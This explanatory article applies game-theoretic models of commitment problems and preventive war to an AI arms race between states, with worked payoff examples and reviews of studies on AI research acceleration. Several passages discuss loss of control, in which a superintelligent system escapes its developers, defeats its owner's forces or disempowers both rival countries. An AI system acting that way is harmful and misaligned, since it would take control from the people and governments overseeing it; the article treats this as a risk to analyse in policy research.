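# Commitment Problems Between States in an Arms Race for Superintelligence, Robot Forces and Weapons of Mass Destruction

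## What is a commitment problem between states?

A commitment problem exists when two sides would both accept a deal, but the deal fails because at least one of them will later have a reason to break it and nothing to stop them. Between states, the deal is often a promise not to do something, such as attack a neighbour or build a weapon. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments that understand each other fully still end up in wars and arms races that leave both worse off.

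The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem over the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, weeks after the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test, the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered an all-out effort to build a bomb hundreds of times more powerful than existing ones. No member endorsed it. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite all nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because instruments would very probably detect preparations that led to a test, and the United States could respond to any violation with its atomic bombs.

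The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Harry Truman, records that three of the five commissioners advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. All five agreed that two hydrogen bomb programmes would intensify the arms race, and that the Soviets could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans could. Commissioner Gordon Dean disagreed with the majority, arguing that renouncing the bomb could give Moscow a monopoly. Fermi and Rabi's safeguard did not fully meet this worry. A test comes late in a weapon's development, and the commissioners put the minimum development time at about three years, so a state that kept its word until it detected a violation might start its own programme years behind.

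In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman ordered the work to continue until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. A Soviet group that included the young Andrei Sakharov had already begun designing a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, according to the website sakharov.space. Sakharov later argued that Moscow would have read American restraint as either a clever trick or stupidity, and would have exploited it in both cases (quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*). The race ended in a rough tie about five years after it began, according to Physics Today.

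Nobody knows whether Stalin would have preferred a world in which neither side had the bomb. Even if he did, he could not have convinced Dean of it, and Soviet leaders would not have believed an American pledge either.

### Why war is a puzzle

The standard account of such failures starts with war rather than weapons programmes. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), pointed out that fighting always destroys something, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on the division that the war eventually produced. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to reach such an agreement, not just that the state that started it expected to gain.

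For example, suppose states A and B dispute a province worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning and taking all of it, and the war costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A should accept any settlement that gives it more than 50. B should accept any settlement that gives A less than 70, since that leaves B more than 30. Both states are therefore better off with any division that gives A between 50 and 70 than with war.

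This set of settlements is the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs. In Fearon's notation, where the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. These costs are measured as shares of the prize's value, so higher stakes narrow the range relative to the prize but never eliminate it. If the province were worth 200 and the war did the same damage, the range would run from 110 to 130, which is a tenth of the prize instead of a fifth.

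The result needs only three modest assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. The prize must be divisible. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake; those who dislike risk will accept even more settlements than the example allows. Fearon thought few leaders had ever enjoyed such gambling, with Hitler a possible exception.

The model also treats each state as a single rational actor. Real leaders can act irrationally, or can benefit from a war while soldiers and taxpayers suffer for it. Fearon accepted that both matter but set them aside to find out whether war could happen without them.

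### Why bargaining still fails

One reason bargaining can fail is that each side knows things the other does not. Suppose B has better troops than A realises and rates its own chance of victory at 70%, while A still rates its own at 60%. A holds out for at least 50 and B for at least 60, so together they demand at least 110 from a prize of 100.

Fearon explained why two states that disagree about who would win a war often can't resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know. A state that exaggerates its strength or its willingness to fight may get better terms, so its rival discounts whatever it announces. A state may also lose a hidden advantage by revealing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even if his forces attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on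 both armies, but it could not have shown the Russians how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

Indivisible prizes are a rarer obstacle. The immediate quarrel behind the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. Fearon found this explanation logically sound but weak in practice, since states can add side payments, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. In the running example, suppose A and B agree to settle the matter by a lottery that A wins 60% of the time. Each gets the same odds as in a war, without the costs, so both should prefer the lottery. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 50 to it. A would then have reason to fight, and B can see this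 before the draw, so B cannot rely on A's promise to accept the result.

Fearon illustrated commitment problems with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather they left each other alone than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of future dealings keeps many merchants honest, because a cheated merchant can refuse the next trade. It doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who is shot dead can't retaliate.

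States come close to this position when striking first gives a large military advantage. With the same prize of 100, suppose that attacking first adds 15 percentage points to either side's chance of winning. A surprise attack by A now succeeds 75% of the time and is worth 65 to A, while one by B succeeds 55% of the time and is worth 45 to B. To keep both from attacking, a settlement must therefore give A at least 65 and B at least 45, which again comes to 110. Both would still prefer a division of 60 to 40 over a war in which they attack simultaneously, which is worth only 50 to A and 30 to B, but neither can trust the other to keep to that division.

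A war that begins this way is pre-emptive, meaning that a state attacks because it believes it is about to be attacked. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that such advantages shrink the bargaining range, which makes other problems, including bluffing and miscalculation, more likely to lead to war.

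In a preventive war, a state attacks now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though it expects no attack soon. The rival would gladly promise to show restraint once it is stronger, but by then it would have no reason to keep that promise. Fearon judged preventive motives more common in history than pre-emptive ones.

Sometimes the concession that would settle a dispute also strengthens the state that receives it. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it did not believe he would stop there. Once he had the islands, he would be in a stronger position to demand more. The Winter War followed, with losses that both governments clearly wished to avoid.

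### Why no court can enforce the promise

Private parties are also tempted to break their agreements, but most of their contracts hold. A lender is willing to lend because a court can seize the borrower's assets if the loan isn't repaid. States have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, a term that doesn't imply general disorder. International courts issue judgments, but none commands a force that could compel a great power to obey.

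Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to the same path. This makes commitment problems worse over time, because the government that made a sincere promise may lose power, or keeping the promise may stop being convenient. A promise between states is therefore credible only if keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes, or if something has made breaking it impossible.

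Anarchy, the absence of an authority that can enforce agreements between states, explains less on its own than many writers once assumed, because it is always present and yet most states are at peace most of the time. Fearon objected that earlier theories pointed to this absence without showing what prevented the two sides from finding a deal that would hold without an enforcer. For any dispute, it is useful to ask what specifically would give one side a reason to break its word.

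Even a good explanation of war will not predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, presents his conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon similarly conceded that anarchy and private information cannot distinguish one crisis from another, because both are constant features of world politics. He looked instead to variables such as the size of a power shift.

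### How it differs from mistrust and from the security dilemma

In everyday speech, two states with a commitment problem "don't trust each other". That phrase covers two situations with different cures.

Jervis used Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt to describe one of them. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter likes the stag best, so the only reason to leave is fear that someone else will. This is simple mistrust, and good information can resolve it, because hunters who could read each other's minds would all stay at their posts.

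More information would not help the gunslingers, because each already knows exactly what the other wants, and that knowledge makes the promise worthless. Fearon's account of commitment problems likewise assumes that the states have no secrets and that their motives never change, yet the deal still fails. In practice, mistrust and commitment problems often occur together, and doubts about a rival's motives can make a commitment problem worse. Spies, hotlines and frank summits can reduce mistrust, but solving a commitment problem requires changing what each side would gain by cheating or what it is able to do.

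The security dilemma is a different problem. Jervis defined it as the situation in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain thought it was directed against Britain.

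A security dilemma can contribute to an arms race even if no state breaks a promise. Fearon argued that the dilemma alone does not explain war, because it leaves open why two frightened states would not negotiate. But the dilemma does involve a commitment problem, because a neighbour's new warships would alarm nobody if states could bind themselves to use their weapons only in defence.

Some historical evidence suggests that the distinction matters. If ignorance alone caused wars, they should become less likely as rivals learn about each other. Powell observed that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it grew *more* certain about Hitler. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, he could see no way to accommodate him. Long civil wars are further evidence. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least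 five years, by which time the two sides usually have a fair idea of each other's strength and resolve. These cases show that better information is not always enough to prevent or end a war, but they don't prove that a commitment problem was at work in each one. Powell allowed that German doubts about British resolve may have played a part in 1939.

### How the theory reached AI

Writers have applied the theory to two hypothetical kinds of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all of them. Definitions of AGI vary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) compare it with the most competent humans, while in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses the test of whether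 a system could substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy.

Rendall and colleagues note that scholars of international relations wrote mostly about narrow AI, built for specific domains. Goldstein applied Fearon's model to a war between humanity and AI systems with goals of their own, and argued that sudden jumps in AI capability would make any bargain between them hard to keep. On rivalry between states, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise its adversaries not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage gained through AI, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and stay ahead. The paper's answer depends heavily on what those adversaries expect. Reassurance looks very difficult if they are confident that the United States would both gain such a lead and abuse it, but if they are unsure, modest measures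 might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

Fearon has since joined the discussion, partly as a sceptic. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent even from a rival with superintelligence. If he is right, the most extreme power shifts in these scenarios are harder to achieve, and a state that falls behind in AI has less reason to attack while it still can.

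## Why does a sudden shift in power undo a bargain?

A state that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to fight this year, and its rising rival has a reason to offer it concessions to prevent a war. But the rising state can concede only so much at once, so it must promise the rest for later, when it will be strong enough to break the promise. Powell showed that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, this problem alone can lead to war, even if each state knows exactly how strong the other is and when the shift will come.

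### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields a benefit of 1 every year. Both value a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit today, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9, so the prize is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize. If the declining state fights now, it has a 50% chance of winning and suffers damage worth 2 whether it wins or loses, so its expected payoff from war is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.

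If the declining state waits, it can get at most 1 this year, because that is all the prize yields. From next year on, the rising state will offer it just enough to prevent a war, which is what a war would then be worth to the declining state. If a war would leave the declining state worse off than getting nothing, the offer will be zero, because the declining state would accept nothing rather than fight.

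A small shift in power does not undo the bargain. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 45%, a war next year would be worth 0.45 × 10 − 2 = 2.5 to it. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, more than the 3 it would get from fighting now, so the rising state can offer enough to prevent war. If the chance falls to 5%, a war next year would be worth less than nothing to the declining state, so it can expect nothing after this year. Waiting is then worth only 1, so it fights now. The declining state fights if its chance would fall below about 42%.

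Both states lose by fighting. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 2, each of them gets 3 from fighting now. If the rising state instead promised the declining state 0.4 a year for ever and kept its promise, the declining state would get 4 and the rising state 6. But the rising state would have no reason to keep its promise after the first year, and the declining state could no longer force it to.

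The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 50% to 5% in steps of 5 points a year. The rising state can then keep the peace by handing over 0.75 of the first year's benefit, and a little less each year after that, until the declining state is too weak to threaten war. The declining state ends up just as weak as it would after a sudden shift, but each year's loss is small enough that a single year's benefit can make up for it.

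A sudden shift does not lead to war if fighting would do enough damage. If war does 6 units of damage to the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 to it, while waiting is still worth 1.

So far, the worst that a weakened state can suffer is to lose the prize. Suppose instead that it expects its rival to destroy it after the shift, and values that outcome at −20, a loss twice the size of the prize. Waiting is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 20 = −17, so it prefers war, which is worth −1. It would fight even if it were unsure, as long as it put the chance of destruction above one in nine. If it were certain, only a war costing more than 22 would deter it.

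| Chance of winning after the shift | Cost of war to the declining state | Worst outcome after the shift | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2 | Loses the prize | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 5% | 2 | Loses the prize | 3 | 1 | War |
| 5% | 6 | Loses the prize | −1 | 1 | Peace |
| 5% | 6 | Destruction, which it expects | −1 | −17 | War |

### How large a shift has to be

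In the example, the rising state has all the bargaining power because it makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) uses the same order of moves to study trade wars, although its formula for when war breaks out leaves out the floor at zero. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps whatever its rival saves by not fighting, so peace is much easier to maintain. With a war cost of 2 on each side, a fall to 5% would no longer cause a war, because the declining state's chance of winning would have to drop below about 2%.

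Under Powell's general rule, no believable offer can keep the peace if the rising state's value from fighting will grow by more in one period than a war now would waste. In the example, each state can secure 3 by fighting now, so a war would waste 4 of the 10. If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 5%, a war next year would be worth 7.5 to the rising state, or 6.75 in today's terms. The gain of 3.75 is just under 4, so some believable offer could still keep the peace. If the chance falls to zero, the gain is 4.2 and no believable offer is enough.

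For very patient states, a shift in the odds undoes a bargain only if it exceeds *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of everything in dispute that war would destroy. If war would destroy 10% of what is in dispute, the odds must shift by more than 11 percentage points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. A nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of almost anything two great powers might dispute. A power shift between them should therefore lead to war only if the weaker side fears something worse than losing the dispute, such as its own destruction.

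Powell found the same mechanism behind other commitment problems. A state that gives up the chance to strike first also shifts power to its rival, because the rival can then strike first. In a later model, Fearon showed that two states can trade territory without war, even if each piece makes the receiver stronger, as long as small concessions change the odds of winning a war only slightly. Bargaining can fail when the next piece, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds abruptly. Powell added that if war destroys a fixed share of the prize, only a fairly large jump is sure to cause a war. For AI, it therefore matters whether better systems translate into military power smoothly or in a jump.

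A bargain may still be possible. In the example with a 5% chance, the rising state needs to hand over 3 this year and has only 1. Liu and Wen cite work by Krainin and colleagues showing that borrowing can solve this problem, because it lets the rising state pay up front out of its future gains. Liu and Wen themselves propose that the rising state keep trade barriers, which shrink the prize and so give the declining state less to win by fighting. They argue that barriers between the United States and China had this effect before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

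Neither solution would help much against a rival that is about to become dominant. A lender might have no way to collect the debt. In the last row of the table, the rising state would have to pay 17 in advance, more than the entire prize is worth.

Powell also described a slower route to war. To keep deterring a rival, a state must keep paying for armed forces, and it may prefer to fight once and stop paying. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider starting a war at the best available moment. He seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but to have worried about how long the country could afford it. The United States never started that war, even though its leaders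 expected the Soviet Union to build a large nuclear force.

### When a state cannot see whether a shift is coming

In Powell's model of preventive war, the shift in power comes from outside causes, such as faster economic growth. Debs and Monteiro (2014) object in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If its rival can see those investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making them, and peace prevails. If the state can hide them, it may be tempted to finish the work in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is making such investments.

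In the running example, the declining state might need little evidence to attack. Suppose the war cost is again 2, and the declining state suspects a secret programme that would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 5%. If the programme exists, waiting is worth 1. If it doesn't, the odds stay even and waiting is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. Fighting is worth 3 either way, so the declining state does better by attacking if it thinks the probability of a programme is above about 26%. If its estimates were accurate on average, almost three-quarters of the wars it started when just above that threshold would be against states with no programme.

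AI may be especially hard to observe. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't easily be counted, unlike planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. But Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects that US projects won't be secure enough to stop China from following their technical progress (*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*). Even if spies learn what a new system can do today, they can't tell their government how it will change the balance of power.

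In Debs and Monteiro's model, perfect information keeps the peace only because the rising state believes that investing openly in military power would lead its rival to attack. That condition may not hold in this arms race, because a state may think its nuclear-armed rival would never dare to attack, and so invest openly anyway.

### Would superintelligence be such a shift?

War between nuclear powers would be so destructive that an ordinary military advantage from AI probably wouldn't justify one. Much of the debate is therefore about whether superintelligence could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting dominance over all its rivals. A state whose rival was about to gain such an advantage could face the situation in the last row of the table, with almost no chance of winning a later war and no guarantee of survival.

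Such an advantage could begin with AI research itself. Once AI systems can do the work of human AI researchers, a developer can run many copies of them, and each generation can help build a better one. Delaney argues that a small lead could then grow quickly, because chips and algorithms can still improve a great deal. The leading state could use its better AI to interfere with rival projects, and could turn its lead into economic, then industrial and finally military superiority.

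Faster invention would make each month of that lead more valuable. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could plausibly bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a state one year behind would be behind by what used to be ten years of progress.

Several things could keep the gap small. A rival might steal the leader's model weights, the numbers set in training that make the system work. If it could keep stealing them as progress accelerated, neither side would get far ahead. A rival might also copy published ideas, or build similar systems a few months later. Delaney notes that theft would help China less if it lacked the computing power to run the stolen models on the same scale.

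New weapons also take time to build. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre argue that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. An AI system might design a better missile defence in a week, but someone would still have to build the radars and interceptors, and the rival could use that time to catch up or negotiate. A shift that takes ten years is much easier to bargain over than one that takes six months. A state also can't impose its will on a rival that can still destroy its cities with nuclear weapons.

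*Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that it is not at all clear that AI could produce a decisive strategic advantage. These objections make such an advantage less likely, but none rules it out. Theft doesn't help a state that lacks the chips to use what it steals, and slow factories matter less if the leader can do most of the damage with software.

The risk of war depends on what governments believe, even if they are wrong. Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. One reason for doubt is that many influential people in China seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If progress is slow, no decisive lead may emerge, and if it is extremely fast, the weaker state may not notice until it is too late to respond. Delaney thinks progress over months to years would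 probably give China enough time to see the danger and respond, and a preventive war makes the most sense in that range.

The weaker state might also fear a disaster that its rival doesn't intend. If the United States lost control of a superintelligence, the system might disempower both countries. Delaney notes that this would be no better for China than American domination. A sincere American promise of restraint would not prevent such a loss of control.

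### How fast AI research is moving

The most direct evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After eleven weeks of work with the US developer Anthropic, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

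That figure is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. That may mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

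METR's wider tests of public models also show rapid progress. They measure a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, and an update with much longer tasks found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

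In the same tests, models showed weaknesses in work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. An AI system that can write code but can't choose a good research question still needs human researchers to direct it.

Even doubling the speed of AI research is far from an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better models do more research work, which adds to total research effort and so produces better models. The extra work could fail to add to total effort if experiments need more computing power than a developer has. Davidson thinks METR's results rule out the strongest version of this objection, because research has already roughly doubled in speed without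 hitting that limit, but the limit could still appear later. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. He notes that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

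None of this evidence directly measures the gap between states. If Anthropic moves twice as fast while a foreign rival keeps its old pace, a lead of one year's progress at the old pace grows to two years' worth after one year and three after two. If the rival speeds up equally, it stays the same number of months behind, but each month contains twice as much progress, so a rival six months behind would lack what used to be a year's worth. Faster research could therefore widen the gap in capabilities even if espionage and imitation kept the delay constant.

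A foreign government would also find it hard to tell how far the process had gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could not settle that question even with extensive private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, so a government in Beijing would have to rely on spies' reports and whatever the company chose to publish.

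## Why do rivals race when both would rather slow down?

A state that slows down alone may fall behind without becoming much safer, because its rival can still build the dangerous system. So each state can have a reason to race even if both would prefer that neither did.

The most important danger in this debate is loss of control, in which people can no longer constrain a superintelligent system that has begun to act in ways they did not intend. A race makes this more likely because it leaves developers less time and money for safety. Past arms races also carried the risks of being overtaken and of war, but Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a new kind of risk. A system that escaped its developer's control would threaten both the developer and its rival.

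### One prize and one shared danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two states that decide at the same time whether to develop AGI cautiously or to race, which means moving resources away from safety. One state is certain to develop AGI first and gains *A*, while the other adopts the technology later and gains a smaller amount, *B*. If both take the same approach, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one races, the cautious state comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either state races, each loses *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons, and conflict between great powers.

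Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. If both states are cautious, each expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. A state that races alone expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, minus *c*. The table gives one state's expected payoff in each case.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State is cautious | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| State races | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

Racing improves a state's position by 16 whatever its rival does (the general formula is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), here 0.2 × 80). But racing adds the cost *c* only if the rival would have held back, because a racing rival imposes that cost anyway.

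If *c* is 10, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. So they both race and get 50, although they would have got 60 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If *c* is 30, a state that races against a cautious rival gets only 46, so neither state has a reason to abandon mutual caution. But mutual racing is also stable, because a state that held back alone would get 14 instead of 30. This is a version of the Stag Hunt, in which the states need to reassure each other. A state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above 16 ÷ *c*, which is 80% if *c* is 20, 53% if *c* is 30, and 16% if *c* is 100.

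The threshold of 16 is harder to reach than it may sound, because *c* is an average over good and bad outcomes. If racing adds a 10% chance of catastrophe, mutual caution is stable only if the catastrophe is worse than a loss of 160, which is twice the gap between coming first and second.

The model leaves out a good deal, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racing states might create more danger than one. If the second racer added more than 16 to the expected harm, a state would do better to hold back even against a racing rival. Some scholars also doubt that a race is harmful overall. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps discusses how faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If racing did more good than harm, *c* would be negative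 and both states would be right to race. Abraham and colleagues find a negative *c* implausible.

### When the threat of punishment works

Rivals who will meet again can sometimes deter cheating by threatening to retaliate. Abraham and colleagues therefore also study a game with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. Each state stays cautious as long as the other does. If either cheats, both race from then on.

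This threat can keep both states restrained even when *c* is 10. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the states gain nothing until it does. A state that cheats has a 10% chance of getting the favourable odds, worth 66, and a 90% chance of ending up in a mutual race, worth 50. It gets 51.6 on average, less than the 60 it would get by keeping the deal. But if AGI has a 90% chance of arriving in each round, cheating yields 64.4 on average, because the game will probably end before the rival can retaliate. The deal holds only if the chance per round is below 62.5%.

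A round is best understood as the time a state needs to discover cheating and respond. If a breakthrough is probably years away and the rival can detect cheating within a month, the threat of retaliation is strong. If detection takes as long as the breakthrough, the threat has almost no force.

Whether the deal holds also depends on what states earn while they wait for AGI. Suppose racing brings a state an extra 1 per round from better AI products. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, the wait lasts nine rounds on average, and cheating is now worth 60.6. This small commercial benefit is enough to break the deal, even though both states would still prefer the deal to a permanent race.

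In this version, the two states return to equal odds once the cheating is discovered, but a real cheat would keep its head start. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) account for that head start in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two companies that choose how fast to advance while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. When the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

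For example, suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, while safety research moves at half of full speed. Suppose too that the annual risk of disaster is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety. If that risk is below about 5%, the companies can't sustain a joint slowdown. Between 5% and 10%, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable, so either could happen. Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

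Secrecy matters most in the middle range. If the companies discount future profits at 15% a year, an annual risk of 5.5% keeps them both restrained only if each would discover the other's cheating within about a year. At a risk of 7%, discovery could take more than four and a half years. The inputs are invented, so these figures are not forecasts, but they illustrate why an agreement can survive slower detection when the race is more dangerous.

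### Sabotage and unequal rivals

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early model of an AI race. In the model, competition leads teams to skimp on safety, and the danger grows when they know more about each other's progress. A team that learns it is only just behind may cut corners to catch up. Monitoring whether rivals keep their promises can still help, because a state that learns its rival is keeping a promise has less reason to race.

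Whether rivals race also depends on the gap between them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who each choose whether to race or pause. In one case that fits the paper's formulas, the leader has a 73% chance of winning if both make the same choice, the loser gets nothing, and a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the laggard pauses, the leader has no reason to race, because racing raises its chance of winning to 85% but lowers its chance of winning safely from 73% to 72%.

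The laggard has much more to gain from racing. By racing while the leader pauses, it raises its chance of winning safely from 27% to 37%. It will do so unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. For evenly matched states, that threshold is only about 0.8. The weaker side may therefore be harder to keep in an agreement, even if the leader would gladly stop.

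States can also try to slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, begins with a game in which the US and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated. But each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

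Repeated play can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but here it makes matters worse. Repetition deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to punish it, and a wonder weapon could remove that ability.

Root finds more room for cooperation when the dangers of misuse, loss of control and proliferation accumulate over time. A 2% annual risk of disaster might look tolerable to a government that thinks one year ahead, but it adds up to about 18% over ten years.

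### Would a race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who sees a strong reason to race should also expect the race to be very dangerous. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. They say the case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

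If both are true, a rival that sees what it is about to lose might attack the project. Loss of control would also be disastrous, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its owner's too. It would also be more likely, since a lead is decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. Finally, the few people in charge of such a system could overthrow their own government, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

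Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as the Stag Hunt. A state would build superintelligence only if it feared that its rival was doing the same.

But a decisive advantage raises the value of winning as well as the harm from racing. If coming second in the RAND example means subjugation, worth −200 instead of 20, the threshold for *c* rises from 16 to 0.2 × 300 = 60. Katzke and Futerman treat subjugation and loss of control as equally bad, so the only good outcome for a state is to win safely. Racing against a cautious rival raises the state's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. Racing is therefore worthwhile unless it adds more than a 29% risk of disaster, since a 70% chance of coming first times a 71% chance of avoiding disaster is about 50%.

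This calculation assumes that cautious states still build the technology and that one of them still wins. Katzke and Futerman instead consider an agreement that neither state will build it. Both states survive under that agreement, so a state that cares only about survival has no reason to race if it is sure its rival will comply. Their argument therefore supports a halt much more strongly than it supports a slower race that still ends with the technology being built.

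Whether rivals race also depends on how sure each can be that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. The United States then goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of Chinese cheating below 10%.

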